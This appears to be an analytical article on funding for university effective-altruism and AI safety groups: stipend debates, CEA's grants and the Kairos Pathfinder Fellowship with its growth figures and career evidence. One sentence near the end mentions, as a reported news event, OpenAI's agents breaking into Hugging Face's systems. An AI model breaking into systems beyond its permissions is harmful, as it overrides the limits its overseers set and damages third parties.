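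Zach Stein-Perlman replied that the argument was circular. Open Philanthropy evidently believed that ending stipends would do more good once it counted the effect on reputation, so it was following its principles. If it had misjudged that effect, it had made an ordinary mistake.

Habryka answered that this defense could excuse almost anything, including misstating one's principles whenever that got better results. He objected that the reputational benefit depended on students misunderstanding cost-effectiveness, a concept the club was supposed to teach them, though he did not want funders to ignore appearances altogether.

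David T questioned whether the stipends had been cost-effective to begin with, since paid organizers may do more work than volunteers without the extra work being worth the money. An organizer's main job is to interest other students in altruism, and being paid well for work that most student societies leave to volunteers could make them less persuasive. In that case, the damage to reputation should count in judging whether stipends are cost-effective, rather than being treated as a separate concern. Habryka conceded that he was inferring Open Philanthropy's view. Its staff had told him that university groups were among its most cost-effective grants, and he said he would change his mind if someone there told him otherwise.

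Another commenter, JWS, asked readers to bear in mind a wider conflict between Lightcone and Good Ventures, which appeared to have stopped funding Lightcone. JWS, an outsider, warned that this account might be very inaccurate. Even if the account is accurate, it does not answer Habryka's argument.

That argument is stronger for EA groups than for AI safety groups, because a club that teaches cost-effectiveness is in an awkward position if its funder rejects a cost-effective expense over appearances. This is less of a problem for a club that teaches machine learning and AI policy. But the case for ending the stipends is also weaker for AI safety groups, if Zabel was right that good pay looks less odd in that field. Rose applied the same rule to both kinds of group and did not say whether the survey had found any difference between them.

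Jason, another commenter, proposed keeping stipends for organizers with financial need and capping them at the usual wage for student jobs at their university. Evidence of need could include a student's financial aid, their family's expected contribution to fees, or a paid job they were giving up. Organizing a group helps people get jobs in the field, so unpaid posts favor students whose families can support them. CEA staff had earlier suggested something similar for UGAP, but Rose did not discuss the idea.

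An organizer named Weronika made a similar point in a comment on CEA's post. She had expected to need a job to cover her living costs, and did not think she could combine it with her studies and an EA group. She was the group's only organizer, and she called a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy the "single most important thing" that let her set it up. She feared that without such grants some groups would close and others would become a hobby for wealthier students.

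One commenter guessed that few organizers had applied because of financial difficulty. Another argued that financial difficulty was too strict a test, since paid work is normal for students, and cited a survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week. This commenter acknowledged that student committees are usually unpaid, but thought they took only about two to five hours a week. Joris Pijpers of CEA thought Weronika was probably right that some people would not organize without a stipend, and wanted to find out how many.

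### EA groups under CEA in 2025 and 2026

CEA said in December 2024 that it was considering part-time pay and hoped to publish more about it by summer 2025. According to *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, CEA's application page for the fall 2026 round, the program still includes no stipend. CEA's grants for group expenses cannot be used to pay for anyone's time either.

Those grants became the main source of money for EA groups and had more rules than Open Philanthropy's. In January 2025, CEA (2025) listed the same usual range as in 2023. CEA later set default amounts by group size: $400 to $1,500 for smaller groups, $1,500 to $4,500 for medium ones and $4,500 to $9,000 for larger ones, adjusted for the local cost of living. It allows up to $5 a person for snacks at an event and $150 a person for a two-night retreat, but does not pay for coworking space.

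At least one organizer in each group must first pass a 20- to 25-minute interview about effective altruism and running a group. About three quarters of active lead organizers have passed. CEA advises groups to apply two months before they need the money. According to a comment on *Maybe do the thing you wish CEA would do*, a few university groups were "really annoyed" at how slow and opaque the process felt, although the commenter thought most EA grants moved at the same pace.

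CEA stopped all payments to groups in the summer of 2025 because it was preparing to leave its parent charity, Effective Ventures, which needed time to close down its grantmaking systems. In *Important announcement for groups: pause of grant payouts* (2025), CEA warned that it would pay nothing from June 1 to July 31. It expected the pause to mostly affect groups whose semesters began around then, for example in Australia, Brazil, India and South Africa. The EA Infrastructure Fund, an occasional alternative, belonged to the same charity and also paused new grants. A year earlier, these groups could have applied to Open Philanthropy instead.

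CEA resumed payments on August 11, starting with universities whose terms began that month, as it announced in *Apply now: Group Support Grants are back* (2025). It encouraged every EA group to apply and said too few had done so before. The separation that had caused the pause was still unfinished in February 2026, when CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) gave a new target of early to mid-2026.

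CEA meanwhile put more of its effort into the ten pilot universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. CEA's university team reported that the groups there averaged 32 applications for their introductory courses in the fall of 2024, up from 14 a year earlier. The earlier data were incomplete, and two of the groups had started from zero.

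*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the pilot groups and for the much larger number of groups that receive CEA's standard support. OSP alone supported over 100 university EA groups in the year to June 2025, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
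| Pilot groups: people at introductory events | 205 | 638 | +211% |
| Pilot groups: introductory course graduates | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Pilot groups: highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | +133% |
| Standard support: people at introductory events | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | +50% |
| Standard support: introductory course graduates | about 650 | about 700 | +8% |
| Standard support: highly engaged members | about 200 | about 275 | +38% |

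The percentage changes in the table are calculated from the counts. Li and colleagues reported higher percentages in three cases, including 209% for the rise from 113 to 235 graduates, apparently because they divided the new figure by the old one without subtracting 100%.

If there were still ten pilot groups in 2025, they averaged 8.4 highly engaged members and 23.5 course graduates each. CEA's targets for 2026–27 are at least eight highly engaged members and 50 course graduates per group. But CEA increased the number of groups in both programs during 2025, so the true averages may be lower, and some of the growth came from adding groups. CEA did not estimate how many of these people would have become involved anyway.

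It is hard to tell from these figures how the loss of stipends affected groups. Many grants made before the deadline ran until the summer, so the fall of 2025 was probably the first semester in which almost no EA organizer had a stipend. The groups on standard support drew about 50% more people to introductory events, but barely more finished a course. Organizers having less time might explain this, but so might wider advertising that reached less interested students.

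By June 2026 a new organization, the Network for EA Support and Training (NEST), was offering some support that CEA did not. Its founders were Matt Reardon, a former careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, and Sarah Bluhm, who had worked on CEA's university team. They planned to concentrate on seven universities, hire full-time organizers and give groups up to $20,000 for expenses. Reardon praised the groups at Chicago, Berkeley and Yale, but wrote that many others at the universities he was considering had only one to three committed members, and that some universities had no group. He had an interest in showing that more support was needed, but four of CEA's ten pilot universities (Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Columbia) were on his list of places where he most wanted to find organizers.

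## Kairos and the Pathfinder Fellowship

CEA piloted mentoring for AI safety organizers within its Organiser Support Programme (OSP) for two semesters. It then hired Agustín Covarrubias, a former software engineer at the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, to build separate support for AI safety groups and move it out of CEA within about six months.

In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) planned to copy much of what CEA did for EA groups, because AI safety organizers had far fewer guides and templates. But he thought AI safety groups also had needs of their own, because members needed technical training, organizers had to communicate very differently, and the field's needs changed quickly. He wanted to develop new advice with established groups, starting with a month at Harvard, Stanford and MIT.

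He also wanted a name and website separate from effective altruism (EA). OSP was publicly an EA program, and he thought a new identity was important for attracting organizers from outside EA. He was unsure how much effort to spend on reaching them, partly because he had not decided how high a standard to set for new organizers.

In April 2024, CEA advertised for a second co-founder. The advertisement cited early evidence, without describing it, that some of EA groups' methods did not suit AI safety groups. The project had no guaranteed funding, so CEA offered to pay the co-founder (probably $50 to $80 an hour in the United States) only until late July. The spin-off also suited CEA's plan to focus on principles-first EA groups.

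The mentoring branch became the Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP), which kept OSP's format. According to CEA, FSP's first independent round accepted 35 organizers from 31 groups.

Neav Topaz joined Covarrubias as co-founder and co-director of the new organization, which they announced on October 25, 2024, in *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024). Kairos also took over the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers for three-month, part-time projects.

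Good Ventures lists a grant of $886,285 to Kairos for advising, workshops, residencies and mentoring for AI safety groups. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* dates the grant to October 2024, and the wiki also records $195,000 for general support in June 2025. In March 2025, Kairos still consisted of its two founders and was looking for a third employee.

### What thirteen groups had learned

Shortly before the launch, Covarrubias and Ovic (2024) collected organizers' views on what worked. *AI Safety University Organizing* draws on organizers from 13 groups, out of an estimated 70 or so. The two held an online meeting in June, and asked 11 universities for written retrospectives and received seven. In August, about 15 organizers at the OASIS workshop voted on 21 claims and discussed eight of them. The table gives some of the vote counts, which include half votes.

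| Claim | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Course members should do the reading during sessions | 9 | 2 |
| Introductory courses should be selective, for example accepting under half of applicants | 9 | 2 |
| Advertising should mention catastrophic risks explicitly | 9 | 0.5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, even if it sounds gloomy | 3.5 | 8 |
| Sharing social events with the EA club is fine | 3.5 | 9 |
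| Even introductory courses should include hands-on work such as coding | 2.5 | 7 |
| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| Research projects are a good next step after the introductory course | 7 | 5 |
| Most groups do too little outreach to faculty | 8 | 3 |

In the two votes on honesty, nearly everyone wanted to name catastrophic risks in advertising, but most rejected being as truthful as possible. The second claim combined truthfulness with gloom, so some organizers may have been objecting to the gloomy tone.

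Covarrubias and Ovic attached a confidence level to each lesson. They labeled hands-on work and selecting for talent "uncertain", although voters had rejected both by wide margins. They were also uncertain about research projects, because groups that had run their own had mixed results at best. Organizers generally preferred to send members to outside programs such as SPAR, which Covarrubias was about to take over.

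These are the opinions of a small number of organizers, many from groups that Covarrubias and Ovic considered among the best in the world. The review did not test whether, for example, a selective course led more people into the field than an open one. It also only partly supports the idea that AI safety groups need their own advice. Printing the readings, serving dinner and planning for the next leaders would help almost any student club, while the lessons about technical bootcamps, graduate students and professors are more specific to AI safety. The vote against sharing social events with EA clubs suggests that many organizers wanted the separate identity Covarrubias had planned, although they disagreed about how far to distance themselves from EA.

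### How Pathfinder works

Open Philanthropy handed most of its funding for AI safety groups to Kairos in July 2025 because it considered Kairos a strong team with a good record of supporting organizers. It also thought organizers benefited from more active support than it had given them. Kairos combined the money with FSP's mentoring and called the result the Pathfinder Fellowship.

At the launch, Kairos offered each group an initial $500. Fellows then draft a budget with their mentor's help, and Kairos bases longer-term funding on that budget. The money can pay for meals, rooms, speakers and computing. Kairos said it would fund groups at about the level Open Philanthropy had, with a similar bar for acceptance.

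Most student groups are not legal entities, so Kairos pays their expenses through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which acts as their fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor holds and manages a project's money and handles its accounts and legal compliance. Organizers get a card with a spending cap, whereas Open Philanthropy had sent money to their bank accounts. Kairos expected the card to simplify organizers' taxes and make spending easier to track.

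Some graduate students can also receive a stipend, but undergraduates cannot, as under Open Philanthropy's last rules. When Pathfinder opened, Kairos had not decided how to pay the graduate students and thought BERI might hire them as contractors or employees.

Experienced organizers who do not need a mentor can apply at any time for a Pathfinder Support Grant. These grants cover a group's general budget or add money for a specific activity, such as a hackathon. They are the closest equivalent to the old University Organizer Fellowship, and Kairos modeled the application on it.

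The Pathfinder Fellowship accepts people anywhere in the world who help lead a university AI safety group or plan to found one. Groups focused on AI policy, AI security or the welfare of AI systems qualify, as do technical groups. Fellows must know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner, and mentors typically need at least a year's experience running a group.

Combining advice with money could recreate the awkwardness CEA found when UGAP mentors screened applicants. Pathfinder avoids part of this because Kairos' own staff review applications. But a fellow may still hesitate to tell the mentor who is helping with the group's budget that a course is failing.

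The terms had changed little by the fall 2026 round, which closed to applications on July 28. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* again offers mentoring and funding, but its introduction gives no amounts, so the $500 may no longer apply. The form takes about an hour and asks applicants to record themselves answering two short questions. Each organizer applies separately, and Kairos makes most decisions without an interview.

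### Growth and grants

Kairos has said the program grew from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. Based on CEA's count for fall 2024, the increase under Kairos looks smaller.

| Round | Organizers | Groups or universities | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early round, date not given | 15 | not given | Kairos |
| Fall 2024 | 35 | 31 groups | CEA |
| Fall 2025 | 65 | 51 universities | Kairos |
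| 2026 | over 100 | not given | Kairos |

The figure of 15 may refer to one of the pilot rounds inside CEA. Counting from the first independent round, the number of organizers still roughly tripled in two years, and Kairos achieved most of that growth with a staff of two or three. Kairos had fellows in 11 countries in fall 2025. Its figures for that semester work out to fewer than 1.3 fellows per university, even though it encourages all of a group's main organizers to apply.

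It is harder to say how many groups exist because of Kairos. In October 2025, Kairos credited Pathfinder with growing the worldwide network from "a few dozen to nearly 100" groups. But Covarrubias and Ovic had counted about 70 a year earlier, before Kairos launched. If both counts are right, the number of groups rose by less than half that year, and some of the new ones would probably have started without help.

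The same October 2025 post put Pathfinder's grants to groups at more than $1.4 million, or about $14,000 each across nearly 100 groups. Kairos had taken over Open Philanthropy's program only eleven weeks earlier, so the total may include money Kairos had promised but not yet paid. The total also exceeds the $1.08 million in the two recorded grants to Kairos, so Kairos had another source of money for groups. Kairos' *Head of SPAR*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, repeats the $1.4 million figure, though the total by then was presumably higher.

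### The $50 million grant and the plans for groups

Around the start of September 2026, Kairos (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had given it $50 million for two years. This is more than eight times what the University Organizer Fellowship had paid out by April 2024, but it covers all of Kairos' work, which now includes SPAR, the Global Challenges Project's workshops and the Generator Residency, which trains people for non-research jobs such as running projects. Kairos also planned an incubator for new organizations, a team for short-term projects and a shared database of job candidates. It had grown from three employees in January to 12 and wanted to have 18 by the end of the year.

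Kairos' *Head of Groups*, an advertisement with a deadline of September 25, puts funding for university groups at $9.5 million over the next two years. Kairos does not say whether this is part of the $50 million, though the matching two-year period suggests it is. Split evenly among 100 groups, it would be $47,500 each per year. Open Philanthropy's last guidance put common requests at $2,000 to $10,000. An ordinary group is unlikely to receive close to that average, because a few large groups cost far more and some of the money may go to new kinds of support.

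Until 2026, Kairos mostly gave groups money and matched their organizers with mentors. It now wants to hire full-time organizers who each look after several groups in a region. It also plans to start groups at strong universities that lack one, run residencies where organizers can learn from one another, and give the best groups more direct help. The new head of groups, who will report to Topaz, can choose among these ideas. Kairos hoped to fill the post by early November.

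Regional organizers would revive part of CEA's Campus Specialist program, but each would cover several universities. This would cost less per group but leave less time for each campus. Hiring could also take up much of the leaders' time, as it had at CEA. Kairos had ten jobs open when it announced the grant.

### Evidence on careers

Kairos' main evidence of results is a count of about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organizations after going through its programs. Kairos had an AI agent search for past participants' current jobs. Staff then checked each person by hand and counted only those at organizations they considered committed to AI safety or policy. Kairos calls the count conservative, and the method could easily miss people with little public information about their work.

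Kairos said in the *Head of Groups* advertisement that it had trained more than 1,200 people, so the 80 are about 7% of participants. That share will probably rise because many participants are still students. Kairos did not give separate counts for its programs. SPAR had 309 participants in fall 2025, almost five times as many as Pathfinder, so it may account for most of the jobs.

The count also seems to leave out the people Pathfinder is most meant to help. It includes an organizer who takes a job at an AI safety organization, but probably not a student who attended that organizer's reading course, unless the student later joined a Kairos program. The figure of 80 could therefore understate what Pathfinder achieves while overstating Kairos' effect on the people counted.

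Kairos believes that a large fraction of the 80 owe their jobs mainly to its work. It points out that it reaches people early, that many of them had used no other AI safety program, and that it surveys participants before and after its programs. None of this shows what they would have done without Kairos. Pathfinder selects people who already lead a group or want to start one, and such people are unusually likely to look for work in the field. Someone who had used only Kairos' programs might have found another if Kairos had turned them down.

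News about AI also makes it harder to tell how much difference Kairos makes. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos reports that many people attribute their interest to recent events, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Some of them would have looked for a way into AI safety without Kairos. With so many applicants, Kairos could compare those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, which would be much better evidence of its effect than a count of successes.

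Participants quoted on the Pathfinder Fellowship's website are enthusiastic about it. An organizer at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil believed that without the program, the group would not exist or would have had about a fifth of the impact. Kairos chose these testimonials, so they are weak evidence of the program's typical effect.

Even a popular group may not have a large effect on careers. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes the first year of the group at the University of British Columbia, whose founders had hoped to excite one to three students. Their events drew more than 30 people on average, and over 50 joined their programs. The founders were unsure how the group had affected anyone's career and guessed that the effect was "significant but not huge".

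Kairos also reports that its most promising participants now begin useful work within about five to nine months, compared with its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes the change to a stronger sense of urgency and gives examples of people leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. Kairos had considered moving away from early-career people because advanced AI might arrive before they could contribute, but the new estimate made it more eager to invest in university groups.

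The estimate covers roughly the top 30% of Pathfinder fellows and the top 10% of SPAR participants, as judged by Kairos. Kairos did not publish the number of people or define when impact begins. If staff rate people as promising partly because they move quickly, the estimated time is short partly because of that selection. The estimate could also leave out people who have not yet found work, which would understate the typical wait. It suggests that some students can contribute before they graduate, but it is weak evidence about the average member of a reading course.

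### Worries about the expansion

Readers of Kairos' announcement mostly welcomed it, but some worried about the pace. One advised Kairos to be ready to dismiss people if it grew too quickly, or it could become an organization its leaders did not know how to steer. Another thought it was taking on too many new directions and probably overestimating how clearly it could recognize success in each. That commenter admitted knowing little about how Kairos worked internally, but the concern fits CEA's experience with its focus universities.

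A third commenter asked how Kairos would avoid helping AI companies move faster. If a shortage of safety researchers is slowing the companies down, training more researchers could speed up AI development. This would be especially harmful if the world mainly needed political action.

The reply came from an organizer who ran an AI safety university group and a separate project advising such groups, and who did not work at Kairos. The organizer thought Kairos screened applicants well for genuine concern and helped them consider whether to work on safety at an AI company. Far fewer people work on safety than on making AI more capable, so training one safety researcher for every capabilities researcher would probably still be worthwhile. The organizer believed Kairos's ratio was much better than that. Kairos also supports people going into policy.

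The questioner was not satisfied and gave an example. Suppose AI progress requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and high salaries already attract plenty of people to capabilities work. Training equal numbers of both might then speed up progress by easing the shortage of safety researchers. The organizer's point about neglect does not answer this, because in the example that shortage is holding the companies back.

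Whether the example resembles the real world depends on what safety researchers do and where they work. Kairos could help answer part of this by publishing how many of its 80 people went to AI companies and how many to government, universities or independent groups. The questioner wanted a more demanding step, a serious program to encourage people to quit if they conclude they are making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record on this.
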